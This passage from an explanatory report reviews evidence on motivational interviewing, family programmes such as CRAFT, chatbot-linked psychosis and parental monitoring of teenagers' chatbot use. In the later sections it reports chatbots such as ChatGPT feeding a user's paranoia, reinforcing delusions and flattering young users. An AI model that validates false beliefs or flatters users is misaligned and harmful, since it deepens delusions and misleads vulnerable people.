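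The sustain talk may still have reflected a decision to keep drinking rather than caused the drinking. A man who has already made that decision will say so in the second session and will still be drinking three months later. The counsellors' skill was not randomly assigned either, and Singla and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

In a Swiss trial with heavy-drinking men aged about 20, stronger change talk predicted less drinking three months later. Gaume, Magill and colleagues (2013), in *Under what conditions?*, rated how strongly the men spoke in favour of change in 174 sessions. Rating strength may explain why the result differed from Goa, where the raters only counted statements, so "I suppose I should cut down" and "I'm stopping on Monday" each counted once. However, using the method's techniques more often did not produce stronger change talk overall. It led to stronger change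 talk, and through that to less drinking, only when the counsellor was experienced or the client's problems were more severe.

The method can also keep people thinking about change for too long. In *Therapist effects on client drinking across four motivational interviewing sessions*, Magill, Stout and Apodaca (2012) found that among aftercare patients in Project MATCH, more focus on ambivalence was associated with 31% higher odds of drinking, and more emphasis on commitment with 36% lower odds. Counsellors may have returned to ambivalence because the patient was already drinking again, so this doesn't prove that discussing it did harm. But a teenager who asks how to quit Character.AI has probably already decided to and needs a plan.

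If motivational interviewing works by increasing motivation, it should make people readier to change, but the Cochrane review found no clear effect on readiness in any comparison that measured it. Someone talking to a heavy chatbot user might therefore do better to avoid provoking a defence of the habit than to press for promises, which would count as change talk even if the user made them only to end an awkward conversation.

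### Whether people become more truthful

Motivational interviewing should make it easier for people to be honest because, by the disclosure rule described earlier, confiding in a counsellor who does not scold is less risky. Official advice on gambling is based on similar reasoning. NICE, which writes guidance for health and social care in England, warned in January 2025 that shame and fear of disclosure can stop people from talking about gambling. It recommends an empathic, non-judgemental approach together with direct questions such as "Do you gamble?"

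Neither the reasoning nor the guidance shows whether motivational interviewing makes people more honest about their behaviour. A direct test would compare what people admit after motivational interviewing with a record of what they did, and make the same comparison for people who had other treatment or none. None of the gaming and internet trials above did this. They relied on self-reports, so they cannot separate a change in behaviour from a change in honesty.

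If the method does make people more honest, that could hide its benefits when use is self-reported. Suppose people in two groups each use a chatbot for 24 hours a week and admit to half of it. Counselling leads one group to cut down to 18 hours and admit to 90% of that, while the other group doesn't change. The counselled group would then report about 16 hours and the other group 12, so counselling would seem to have increased use.

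| | Actual hours a week | Share admitted | Reported hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselled group | 18 | 90% | 16.2 |
| Other group | 24 | 50% | 12 |

Going by the reports, counselling seems to have made things worse, although actual use fell by a quarter. Reports can also overstate progress if clients who like their counsellor describe the improvement they think he hopes for, as the Turkish pupils may have done.

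Someone who is honest with a counsellor may not be honest at home. NICE tells gambling services to explain that conversations are confidential except in certain circumstances, such as when someone is in danger. The man might tell a counsellor about all 24 hours and still tell his partner about two. It is unclear whether relatives can use the same techniques, since a wife has more at stake than a counsellor and can't promise to be calm.

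### People who see no problem, and goals they did not choose

Motivational interviewing depends on the person having some ambivalence about changing. A person may have no motivation to make a particular change, even if SAMHSA is right that no one is totally unmotivated. A widower who chats with a companion bot each evening, sleeps well and sees his friends may have no reason to cut down. If a counsellor keeps looking for a reason and hears no change talk, the most likely explanation is that the widower doesn't have one.

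Other people do have a problem but don't see it. Gaume and colleagues suggest that motivational interviewing may not suit lower-risk drinkers who haven't sought help. All the pupils in the Turkish trial began with no intention to change, so it would be a counter-example if its results were reliable. People who see no problem may need frank feedback before motivational interviewing, since the man can't feel torn about missing nine school runs until he knows he missed that many.

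Skilful steering is also harder for a client to notice and refuse than open confrontation. If a counsellor calls Maria an addict, she knows what he wants and can refuse, but if he asks more about the drive and doesn't follow up on the comfort, she may leave believing the plan was entirely her own idea. Defenders of the method can fairly reply that every listener chooses what to respond to, and that the client has to agree on the focus. But that agreement protects the client only if it is real. Maria came because she was exhausted, and if her counsellor privately thinks nobody should confide in a machine, he could use the same questions to lead her from sleeping better to giving up the chatbot.

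The risk grows when someone else pays for the counselling, because a parent, partner or employer may already have a goal in mind for the client. The counsellor can tell the client at the start what the payer hopes for, ask what the client wants, and work only on goals that the counsellor and client agree on. For Maria, that could mean driving safely on workdays while still using the chatbot on her nights off.

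## What partners and relatives of adults can do

Counselling only helps people who attend, and the man with the tablet has no plans to see anyone. Many drinkers and drug users don't either. Psychiatric Times' *Enlisting Family Members to Address Treatment Refusal in Substance Abusers* cites research in which only one in five accepted an explicit offer of referral. Some programmes therefore start with the person who does want help, usually a wife or a mother. Researchers mainly judge these programmes by treatment entry, the share of drinkers or drug users who then begin treatment.

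The best-known programmes for relatives of drinkers recommend different approaches. In a Johnson intervention, the relative confronts the drinker. In Al-Anon, she steps back from the drinking, and in Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT), she changes how she responds to it day to day.

### How the programmes work

*ARISE* (Garrett, Landau-Stanton and colleagues, 1997) describes the steps of a Johnson intervention. The relatives secretly gather as many people as they can who matter to the drinker, sometimes including friends and the boss. Each person writes a letter about why the drinker is important to them and what the drinking has done to them, and the group rehearses. They then meet the drinker, often at home, and read their letters aloud. Finally, they say what they will do if the drinker refuses treatment, such as ending the marriage. The meeting is a surprise because the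 method assumes that the drinker is in denial.

Al-Anon is a fellowship for relatives and friends of alcoholics, based on the twelve steps of AA. Its members meet to talk about their own lives. They aim to be "lovingly detached", meaning they keep caring about the drinker but stop trying to control the drinking. Under this approach, the man's partner would stop checking the tablet and waiting up for him, see her friends again, and let him decide whether to get help.

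CRAFT grew out of a behavioural treatment for alcoholism. A therapist usually sees the relative alone and first asks for a detailed account of when the drinking happens. Together they look for triggers, such as particular people and places or the drinker's own thoughts and moods. They also list what he gets from drinking and the problems it causes him. If he drinks to relax after work, the relative looks for another way for him to relax. Those problems show what might make him want to change.

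Safety planning comes before the relative changes anything at home. Some of the changes are meant to be unpleasant for the drinker, and a violent drinker may respond by attacking her. The therapist asks about past violence, teaches the relative to recognise early signs of it and helps her plan her response.

The relative then practises talking to the drinker without anger, often through role-play. For *‘Before, we ended up in conflicts, now we can provide support’*, Siljeholm, Eckerström and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Swedish parents of young adults who used drugs or alcohol. The parents found the sessions on communication and rewards most helpful. One said that scolding their son had previously either started a quarrel or left him standing there taking it.

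In CRAFT, the relative offers small rewards, such as a compliment, a favour or an outing, only when the drinker is sober. She also looks for ways she has been accidentally rewarding the drinking. The *Psychiatric Times* article gives the example of routinely heating up dinner for a family member who comes home late and drunk.

She also stops protecting the drinker from natural consequences. If she has been paying his bills to save him late fees, she tells him in advance that she will gladly help with the bills when he is sober. If he is never sober long enough, the bills go unpaid and he is charged the late fees. Some of the Swedish parents found this hard because they feared their child's health would get worse. Under the method, relatives should let consequences happen only within reason and when it is safe.

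The relative suggests treatment last, after weeks of these changes. She plans what to say, waits for a good moment and finds out beforehand where the drinker could start treatment soon. Throughout the programme she also sets goals for her own life, which she can pursue whether or not he ever accepts treatment.

ARISE, short for Albany-Rochester Interventional Sequence for Engagement, starts with gentle steps and escalates only if they fail. A worried relative phones a clinic, and a therapist spends 10 to 15 minutes asking about the drinking, any violence or self-harm, and what the family has tried. The relative then openly invites the drinker to an appointment and goes even if the drinker refuses. If that fails, friends and relatives hold up to five meetings, with or without the drinker. They consider a version of the Johnson intervention only if those meetings also fail.

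Garrett and colleagues wrote instructions for a man whose wife used alcohol and cocaine. He was to pick a time when she was sober, stay calm, tell her that both of them needed to change, and expect her to get angry but not respond to it. She refused to come in. The therapist then phoned her about the medical risks of stopping suddenly, and she came in that day. She later complained that she would have liked to do it herself.

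ARISE is still not entirely open. In another case, before a man had agreed to anything, the therapist had his brother tell a bride and groom that he would miss their wedding. The evidence for the method is also thin. In a nonrandomized comparison using records from the developers' own clinic, 70% of people whose families had used ARISE engaged in treatment, compared with 68% of people who had referred themselves.

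### The 1999 comparison

Miller, Meyers and Tonigan (1999), in *Engaging the unmotivated in treatment for alcohol problems*, randomly assigned 130 relatives of drinkers who were refusing treatment to one of three kinds of counselling, each offering 12 hours of contact. The counselling prepared relatives for a Johnson intervention, encouraged them to take part in Al-Anon, or taught them CRAFT. The drinker entered treatment in 64% of cases with CRAFT, 30% with the Johnson intervention and 13% with Al-Anon.

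White and Miller's review of confrontation, published eight years later, gives 21% for the comparison groups. That is roughly the average of the Al-Anon group's 13% and the Johnson group's 30%, so White and Miller probably combined the two. The combined figure doesn't show that the Johnson group did more than twice as well as the Al-Anon group.

The Johnson result depends on how many families held the meeting. About 70% never did, but 75% of those who did got the drinker into treatment. If the three groups were of equal size, about 43 families prepared for a Johnson intervention, 13 held the meeting, and ten of those got the drinker into treatment. Across the whole group, 30% of the drinkers, or about 13, entered treatment, so about three did so without a meeting.

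The Johnson intervention's 75% is higher than CRAFT's 64%, but the two figures count different groups of families. The 64% includes every family assigned to CRAFT, even those who did little with it, while the 75% leaves out every family who backed down. The families who went ahead may have been more united, or may have had a drinker who was closer to agreeing. In an earlier study that Garrett and colleagues describe, six of the seven drinkers whose relatives confronted them entered treatment, but 17 other families never held the confrontation, so the overall rate was 25%.

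A relative choosing between programmes doesn't yet know whether she will back out of the meeting, so the rates for whole groups are the better guide, and they favour CRAFT. Families have less reason to rule out the meeting if they are certain they will hold it and have a treatment place waiting, though the trial did not compare such families with similar ones using CRAFT.

The 13% is an unfair measure of Al-Anon, which does not aim to get drinkers into treatment. It aims to improve relatives' own functioning and their relationship with the drinker, and relatives in all three groups improved by similar amounts on both.

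### Later trials and smaller differences

A 2020 meta-analysis found CRAFT about twice as effective as the programmes and control conditions it was compared with. Treatment entry rates were highest, at 77% and 86%, when relatives had both individual and group sessions, and ranged from 13% to 40% when relatives worked through a book alone.

The newest trials are less favourable to CRAFT than the early ones:

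| Trial | Relatives | Entry with CRAFT | Entry with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinkers, US, 1986 | 12 | 86% | 0% (sessions on alcoholism as a disease, referral to Al-Anon) |
| Drinkers, US, 1999 | 130 | 64% | 30% (Johnson), 13% (Al-Anon) |
| Drug users, US, 1999 | 32 | 64% | 17% (twelve-step meetings) |
| Drinkers, Denmark, 2022 | 249 | 29% | 15% (CRAFT self-help book) |
| Young adults using drugs or alcohol, Sweden, 2024 | 113 | 33% | 31% (counselling) |

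The 86% in the first row is six drinkers out of seven.

*Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats* (Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the Danish trial, which assigned 18 ordinary public treatment centres to offer six individual sessions, six group sessions or only a book. After three months, treatment entry was 29% with sessions and 15% with the book, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of entry with sessions to odds six times higher. By six months, entry had risen to 43% with sessions and 32% with the book, and the difference was still not significant.

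Only 60% of the Danish relatives answered the three-month survey. If none of the drinkers whose relatives did not answer entered treatment, the true rates were about 17% with sessions and 8% with the book. The book group was also too small to detect the difference the researchers had planned for. The trial therefore does not show that sessions are no better than a book. Because the book also taught CRAFT, the trial provides little evidence on how CRAFT compares with no help.

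The Swedish trial raises more doubt about CRAFT. The parents in its comparison group had five counselling sessions and a group lesson on drugs. They discussed how they responded to their child's drug use and how the family got along, so they also received practical help. Treatment entry after six months was almost the same in both groups, as were the improvements in the young adults' substance use and in the parents' happiness with the relationship.

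CRAFT has therefore clearly outperformed programmes with a different aim, like Al-Anon, and a programme that most families could not bring themselves to finish. It hasn't clearly outperformed other practical counselling. It may also have done better in the early American trials because Robert Meyers, one of its developers, worked on several of them, and because early trials often arranged rapid access to treatment, which the Swedish team could not do.

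Gambling is the nearest parallel to chatbot use in this research, and it has the worst results. Between 12.5% and 23% of gamblers entered treatment in the studies that the meta-analysis covered. This may be partly because their relatives got so little help. *The Efficacy of Psychosocial Interventions in Minimising the Harm* (Vassallo, DeGiovanni and Montgomery, 2023) lists three Canadian CRAFT trials for relatives of gamblers. In two of them, relatives got at most a workbook and two scheduled phone calls from a therapist. Relatives may also have fewer obvious moments to act because the losses are hidden and the gambler is sober, and heavy chatbot use has both features.

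### A plan for the man's partner

Nobody has tested CRAFT with the relatives of chatbot users, so the following plan is an adaptation. The partner starts by writing down what she knows about how the user spends his evenings.

| What she looks for | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Triggers around him | The children are asleep, she is watching television and the tablet is on the sofa |
| Triggers within him | He has had a bad day or feels that she has criticised him |
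| What he gets | Something answers at once, seems to listen and wants nothing from him |
| What it costs him | He is worn out at work and misses breakfast with the children |
| What might give him the same | Half an hour's talk before ten, or a weekly evening with his brother |

Some of this will be wrong, especially the second row. In CRAFT, relatives often have to guess because the drinker will not discuss the drinking. She can ask him what he gets from the chatbot, but she should ask because she wants to know, not to start an argument.

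She should also decide whether to tell him that she has a plan. *How concerned significant others experience Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT)* (Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that only a few of the 11 women interviewed had told the drinker beforehand that they would seek help. The *Psychiatric Times* article leaves it to the relative and therapist whether to explain the new rewards. Secretly rewarding a husband for good behaviour raises the same objection as steering a client in counselling. The usual defence is that she is changing only her own behaviour, which she has every right to do. But this couple already has a problem with secrets, so she would do better to tell him.

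In the second week she makes one short, specific request and offers to change something herself. She might say, "I missed you at breakfast. I know the evenings are the only quiet you get. Could you take the children on Tuesdays and Thursdays? I'll turn the television off at nine so we can talk."

She then rewards what he does. If he takes the children to school on Tuesday, she thanks him and they have coffee before work. If he joins her at nine, he chooses what they do. A drinker's relative rewards sobriety, but she does better to reward the school run, because he could more easily fake an evening without the chatbot.

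Withdrawing rewards needs more care with chatbot use than with drinking. If a wife leaves the room because her husband is drunk, he loses her company, but if she leaves because he is using a chatbot, he can keep talking to it, and its replies may reinforce his complaint that she is cold. This is speculation, but it is a good reason to add pleasant things to the evening before taking any away.

Natural consequences are awkward too, because the most obvious ones fall on the children. If the partner refuses to drive them, they are late for school. She could agree with him in advance that if he oversleeps when it is his turn to drive, the children will take a taxi and he will pay for it. That way the children still get to school and she gets to work on time. She could also stop making excuses for him when his parents ask why he looks so tired.

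A partner can wait to suggest help until the man has noticed for himself that his chatbot use is causing problems. Suppose it leaves him so tired that he falls asleep during his daughter's school play, and he is ashamed. His partner says nothing that night. The next day, when both are rested, she tells him she has found a couples counsellor with an appointment available on Thursday and would like him to come. If he refuses, she goes alone, as relatives do in ARISE, and asks him again another time.

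She needs to decide beforehand what would count as success, so that the plan doesn't become a way of putting up with the situation indefinitely. Two mornings a week is about eight a month. If he manages seven in the second month, the plan is working, even if he still talks to the chatbot most evenings. If he manages two, she should stop repeating the plan and get advice, or think about what she is prepared to live with.

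### When there is little treatment to enter

All these programmes rely on a clinic being available at the end. The *Psychiatric Times* article warns that a long waiting list would almost certainly undo a relative's efforts. Even in Sweden, parents who had prepared their children for treatment complained that too little was available. People who rely heavily on chatbots will rarely find any specialist service.

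This weakens the Johnson intervention most. It aims to get a drinker to agree to treatment on the spot, and relatives may drive him to the hospital that afternoon. If the man's family extracted the same agreement from him, they would have nowhere to take him, and he would be left with the humiliation and the ultimatum.

CRAFT depends less on treatment, because the changes at home might help even if nobody enters it. Garrett and colleagues describe an English programme that coached worried relatives of drinkers. In 19 cases, 21% of the drinkers entered treatment and another 26% cut down without it. Counting only treatment entry would have missed more than half of these drinkers. The programme had no comparison group, so some of them might have cut down anyway. Parents in the Swedish trial also reported less substance use, although only about a third of the young adults had entered treatment.

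Relatives of people who rely heavily on chatbots should judge progress by the person's sleep, work, school runs and relationship with their partner, and regard entering treatment as one possible step. They can also seek help for whatever lies behind the chatbot use. A doctor can treat insomnia or depression without being an expert on chatbots, and a couples counsellor can work on why the person feels unheard. Services for gaming and internet problems may also accept them.

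A doctor who has never seen such a case may want to know what to ask, and UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026) includes some of the questions from a questionnaire on problematic chatbot use that psychiatry resident Karthik Sarma is developing. They ask whether the person can still complete tasks without a chatbot, prefers it to family and friends, and is honest with others about using it. Sarma adds that no single answer necessarily indicates a problem.

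### What relatives need for themselves

At the start of the Danish trial, the relatives' average score on a standard depression questionnaire was 8.2, and the researchers counted 5 or more as a sign of depression. Scores fell by about two points in every group, including the one that got only a book. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to the programme.

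Several of the women Hellum and colleagues interviewed had never spoken to anyone about the drinking. They said they were relieved to meet someone who took them seriously and did not judge them, and to learn that other people were in the same position. One wanted to hear that it was all right to feel like giving up.

Critics of CRAFT have argued that it focuses too much on getting the drinker into treatment and offers relatives too little unconditional support. In the 1999 trial, relatives improved as much with CRAFT as with Al-Anon, which partly answers this criticism. But the result also means that a relative who mainly wants to feel better does not need to take on a programme of behaviour change, and may prefer a group that asks nothing of her.

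The Human Line is such a group for people affected by chatbots, though mostly for severe cases. Its around 200 online members include people who have lost touch with reality while using chatbots, and their relatives. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), a member called Marie, whose mother has a close relationship with a chatbot, says that because of the group she doesn't have to raise the subject yet again with her husband or friends.

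The group in Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* now gives relatives their own channel because mixing them with users caused trouble. Some users who have only recently begun to doubt their chatbot still speak of it with reverence, which can be very upsetting for someone whose marriage it has damaged. A moderator known as Dex, whose wife came to believe she was talking to spirits through ChatGPT, still finds it useful to hear from former users. Their descriptions of feeling important and heard made him wonder whether he had failed to make his wife feel that way.

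These accounts come from people who found a support group and agreed to talk to reporters. They show what some relatives go through and value, but not how often a group helps.

### When waiting is wrong

The plan for the man's partner takes weeks, which is too long if somebody is in danger. If he has threatened or hit her, she should not begin by withdrawing rewards or letting him face consequences. She needs a safety plan and advice from domestic violence specialists, and she may need to leave. Therapists using ARISE screen for violence and suicide risk at each stage. They also decide in advance who would take the person to an emergency department and when to call a crisis team or the police.

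If someone talks about killing themselves, a partner or relative should call emergency services or a crisis line and stay with the person if it is safe. In the United States, partners and relatives can call or text 988 on someone else's behalf. If they learn of the danger from the person's chat log, they should act on it even though this will reveal that they read the log and may anger the person.

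Delusions, which are false beliefs that evidence does not shift, are the third reason not to wait. Several of the published cases began with ordinary questions. Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT about pi in May 2025 and within weeks believed he had invented mathematics that could break encryption. A man identified as James spent $900 on a computer to rescue ChatGPT from its maker. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project but did not know how serious it had become.

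Such cases seem to be a small minority. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of health records at a large medical centre, which linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. Of those cases, 61% were first episodes of psychosis, so the families may have had no earlier illness to warn them. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which was about 560,000 people when it had 800 million weekly users. The estimate does not show that the chatbot caused the signs.

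Psychiatrists quoted by TIME tell relatives to watch for changes in mood, sleep and social behaviour, and for a growing obsession with fringe ideas. Long hours with a chatbot are not by themselves evidence of a delusion. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Ragy Girgis, a psychosis specialist at Columbia University, adds a less obvious sign, which is stopping medication. Girgis thinks the most common form of the problem involves people who already have a psychotic disorder and whose chatbot use leads them to stop their medication. A relative who learns that someone has done this should contact the person's doctor the same day.

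Clinicians' advice for these cases is closer to imposing a limit than to harm reduction. Girgis says the most important step is to ask the person to use the chatbot less or stop altogether, before the belief becomes fixed. Preda, in a special report for *Psychiatric News*, likewise prioritizes safety, clinical assessment and a pause in harmful chatbot use. The reasoning is that each conversation may strengthen the belief, so cutting back only a little carries a risk that it doesn't carry for the man with the tablet. This is expert opinion, and no trial has tested it.

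A pause in chatbot use can't replace a medical assessment. Sarma points out that heavy use may be an early symptom of psychosis rather than its cause, and compares it to the many showers a patient with bipolar disorder takes when manic. Stopping the showers would not treat the mania. Taking away the chatbot can also cause distress, which one psychiatrist compares to bereavement. And it may come too late to end a delusion on its own. Members of the Human Line describe people who see their delusion everywhere and no longer need ChatGPT to sustain it.

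Adults can refuse to stop using chatbots. The psychiatrist Amandeep Jutla told MedPage Today (2025) that the most important thing for those who refuse is to keep up their relationships with friends, family and colleagues, who can gently challenge mistaken beliefs in a way that chatbots can't. Harm reduction is the second choice in these cases, and the relative's first job is to remain someone the person will still talk to.

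How a partner or relative challenges the belief probably matters. In 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'*, David describes a friend who thought he and ChatGPT had found a flaw in physics. David asked how anyone could know ChatGPT wasn't lying. This started a conversation, though David does not claim it cured his friend. The Human Line's organisers say they have had most success with people who had already begun to doubt. Brooks began to doubt when the authorities he had warned did not reply, and stopped believing after Google's Gemini told him his discovery was impossible.

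Girgis describes a belief held with complete conviction as irreversible, though often treatable. Brooks says he fully believed in his discovery, but he recovered. If his memory is accurate, relatives should not give up on someone who seems completely convinced. They also should not spend weeks looking for the perfect argument while the person sleeps less and less and nobody has examined them.

If the person agrees to see a doctor, or has to go to hospital, the relative should mention the chatbot. In the Star Tribune article *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?*, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, described a dozen patients admitted with psychosis after long use of AI. Most showed him their conversations, but he learned about the others' chatbot use from their families.

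One mother's account shows how little of this a relative can manage alone. Her son, in his early thirties, was taking methamphetamine and talking constantly to ChatGPT, which fed his paranoia. She flew to his house and spent some nights at the top of the stairs while he screamed and threw things in the basement. He did not want her near him but wanted to know she was there. She texted suicide hotlines, and Dex kept her company by text.

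The danger does not end when the person accepts that the belief was false. Brooks had suicidal thoughts after ChatGPT admitted that none of it was real, and remembers intense shame and embarrassment. For the first days, relatives should stay close, ask how the person is and make sure he or she sees a doctor. They should resist the temptation to repeat that the chatbot was wrong, even if they have argued this for weeks.

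## Parents, rules and what teenagers disclose

Parents are responsible for a child's sleep, schooling and safety, so they sometimes have to impose limits that the child hates and that adults would not tolerate from each other. Most people would say a mother is entitled to take away her 14-year-old's laptop, whereas the man's partner can only ask him to log off at midnight.

A parent still can't set a sensible limit on chatbot conversations she doesn't know about. If they happen at one in the morning, when she is asleep, she usually has to learn about them from the child.

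### How parents find things out

In the 1990s researchers told parents to track their children closely, because children rated as closely monitored got into less trouble. Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, pointed out that the studies behind this advice had mostly measured what parents knew, not what they did to find out. A father may know where his daughter was on Friday because he checked or because she told him.

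Stattin and Kerr surveyed 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. Parents' knowledge came mainly from what the child told them. Of the sources of knowledge, this disclosure was also the most closely linked with delinquency, and children who told more got into less trouble. The pattern was the same in children's and parents' answers, and whether or not the child was misbehaving.

The survey can't show that talking to parents keeps children out of trouble, because children with nothing to hide may find it easier to talk. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall add in *A Historical Overview of the Field* that only one disclosure question asked whether the child was willing to tell. A child who answered because a parent insisted could have counted as open.

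Research on teenage drinking suggests that misbehaviour leads to secrecy. In *Assessing elements of a family approach to reduce adolescent drinking frequency*, teenagers who drank were more secretive a year later than those who didn't, by 0.28 for infrequent drinkers and 0.42 for weekly drinkers. Earlier secrecy was a weaker predictor of later secrecy (0.27) than drinking was. Greater parental control went with slightly less secrecy (0.06), which counts against the idea that any control makes teenagers more secretive. A teenager may hide her chatbot conversations because of what is in them, however her parents behave.

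### How parents' reactions affect what they hear next

Tilton-Weaver (2014), in *Adolescents' Information Management*, followed 874 northern Europeans aged 12 to 16 over time to see which change came first. Those who saw their parents as supportive later told them more and kept fewer secrets. Parents' questions and requirements for information generally did not lead to more disclosure, even among teenagers who accepted their parents' authority. Delinquency and secrecy each predicted more of the other.

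How parents react to a confession also matters. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall summarise studies of Swedish teenagers and conclude that angry reactions to news of misconduct do not seem to help. In one of those studies, published in 2010, Tilton-Weaver and colleagues found that bad reactions left older teenagers feeling more over-controlled than younger ones.

That feeling appears again in a larger study. Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, questioned 1,215 adolescents in eight countries at ages 13, 15 and 16. They distinguished three things parents do:

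| What parents do | Example from the study | Link with later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | "How often do your parents ask you about what happened during your free time?" | None overall, but more voluntary telling (0.11 and 0.09) |
| Set rules | Needing permission to go out on weeknights | None |
| Use psychological control | Turning cold when the child does something they dislike | Slightly less, through feeling over-controlled (−0.010) |

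The last figure means that a 13-year-old who reported one standard deviation more psychological control than an otherwise similar classmate would, by this route, score only one hundredth of a standard deviation lower on disclosure at 16. One angry argument is unlikely to stop a child from confiding in her parents for years, though the study doesn't show how it would affect the following week. All the answers also came from the adolescents, so a child who was feeling low may have rated everything about her parents more harshly.

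Rules look harmless here, since they did not predict less disclosure later. At age 13, teenagers with more rules told their parents more (a correlation of 0.35), probably because involved parents both set more rules and hear more from their children. The pattern did not differ significantly between more individualistic countries, such as Sweden, and more collectivistic ones, such as Kenya.

The evidence on parents' questions is less consistent. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence* reports that parents' questioning can make outcomes worse, especially for adventurous teenagers and those who get on badly with their parents. What parents ask about may explain part of the inconsistency. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe American research in which teenagers resisted parents who tried to regulate matters the teenagers considered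 personal. A girl may accept that her mother can ask how late she was up but regard what she told an invented character as nobody else's business, so sleep is the better topic to start with.

### Teenagers who tell nobody

Many young people already consult chatbots about their feelings without telling anyone. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). The research organisation RAND published the results in June 2026. Of those surveyed, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of these users had told nobody. The share seeking such advice had been 13.1% a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

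The 63.3% is based on only about 190 users in the survey, so chance alone could move it by about seven percentage points in either direction. People aged 18 to 21 had much higher odds of being users than those aged 12 to 14, which means many of the silent users were adults who don't answer to their parents.

The survey did not test whether parental pressure kept respondents from disclosing their chatbot use. It recorded age, sex, ethnicity, where people lived and whether they had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health, but not how their parents behaved. As with adults who hide their use, fear of a bad reaction is only one possible reason. McBain and colleagues also asked about any use of chatbots for mental health advice, which is a much broader category than over-reliance, although 42.8% of users sought such advice at least monthly.

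Young people who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months had nearly twice the odds of having used a chatbot for it. Some of them may have told the doctor about their problems without mentioning the chatbot, so a teenager who keeps chatbot use private isn't necessarily hiding the problem too.

Nearly 92% of users found the advice helpful, though RAND's researchers say this may be partly because the chatbots flatter them. The researchers urge parents and doctors to raise the subject. This is reasonable because asking takes little effort, but the survey doesn't show that teenagers would answer.

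### The case for firm rules

A teenager who stays up until two with a chatbot may be the person least able to stop, and she could lose a school year while her parents wait for her to set her own limit. Some teenagers also want more supervision than they get. In *Do Parents Meet Adolescents’ Monitoring Standards?*, a survey of 519 adolescents aged 12 to 17, between 5.5% and 25.8% thought their parents should monitor them more, depending on the topic. These adolescents told their parents less and took more risks than those who wanted no change. A parent who backs off to preserve trust could be leaving them without the supervision they want. But on the same topics, between 8.5% and 23.8% wanted less monitoring.

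The Gothenland study also supports rules and concludes that they help prevent criminal behaviour. But rules that prevent crimes such as car theft may do little about heavy chatbot use in a teenager's own bedroom.

The closest test concerns social media. Geurts, Vossen and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices and Adolescents’ Problematic Social Media*, surveyed 1,928 Dutch adolescents aged 10 to 16 and ran two more surveys at yearly intervals. They distinguished standing rules, such as no phone in the bedroom on school nights, from "reactive restrictions", or orders to switch off immediately. They counted how many of nine addiction-like symptoms each adolescent had.

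Neither rules nor orders to stop predicted a change in symptoms a year later. But when a teenager had more symptoms than usual, parents later set fewer rules (about −0.25) and gave more orders to stop (about 0.25). Geurts and colleagues count anything above 0.12 as a large effect. They suggest that parents lose faith in rules that don't seem to work and end up intervening in the moment. A single survey of these families could easily have made it look as if orders to stop cause problem use.

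Because the study compared each teenager with his or her own usual level, lasting differences between families can't explain the result. But a divorce could loosen the rules and worsen the symptoms in the same year. Only assigning rules at random would exclude that kind of explanation, and none of these studies did that.

The Dutch study's estimates were also imprecise enough to be consistent with a small benefit from standing rules and even a fairly large one from reactive restrictions. Only 712 adolescents were left in the third survey, and those who dropped out had started with more symptoms. The study measured symptoms rather than sleep, and its rule score combined bedtime rules with rules about content, place and total time. It could therefore have missed the benefit of a bedtime limit that let a child sleep two hours longer without changing how much she thought about the app.

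The case for age limits may be stronger than the case for limiting an existing habit. Geurts and colleagues mention alcohol research in which strict rules protected mainly adolescents who had not yet started drinking. Dutch children typically get a smartphone at about the age of nine, so many in the study probably already had one. A rule against companion apps before a certain age also takes less away from a child who has never used one, so it should provoke less reactance. But the child gets no practice with her parents nearby, and may start in secret at a friend's house.

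How parents present a limit probably matters as much as how strict it is. An earlier study by the same group, *Predicting Adolescents' Problematic Social Media Use From Profiles of Internet-Specific Parenting Practices*, compared families with similarly strict internet rules. Teenagers whose parents were also responsive and gave them some autonomy had fewer symptoms, at the time and later, than teenagers whose parents were only strict. Parents find it easier to be warm towards a child who isn't causing trouble, so part of the difference may predate the rules. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat warmth and strictness as alternatives.

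Most teenagers won't need a crackdown on their chatbot use. OpenAI says they use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). That could still be nearly 20 pupils in a school with 1,000 users. The figures are the company's own and cover only ChatGPT.

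### What ChatGPT shows a parent

OpenAI put its protections for users aged 13 to 17 into a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. This version switches on automatically if a user gives an age in that range or the company's software estimates that they are under 18. A parent who wants more control has to link their account to the teenager's, and the teenager has to accept.

According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can turn off voice conversations, image generation and the chatbot's memory of earlier chats, and can set one period of "quiet hours" when the teenager's account doesn't work. The parent cannot read any conversations. Either of them can end the link at any time, but the parent gets a message if the teenager does.

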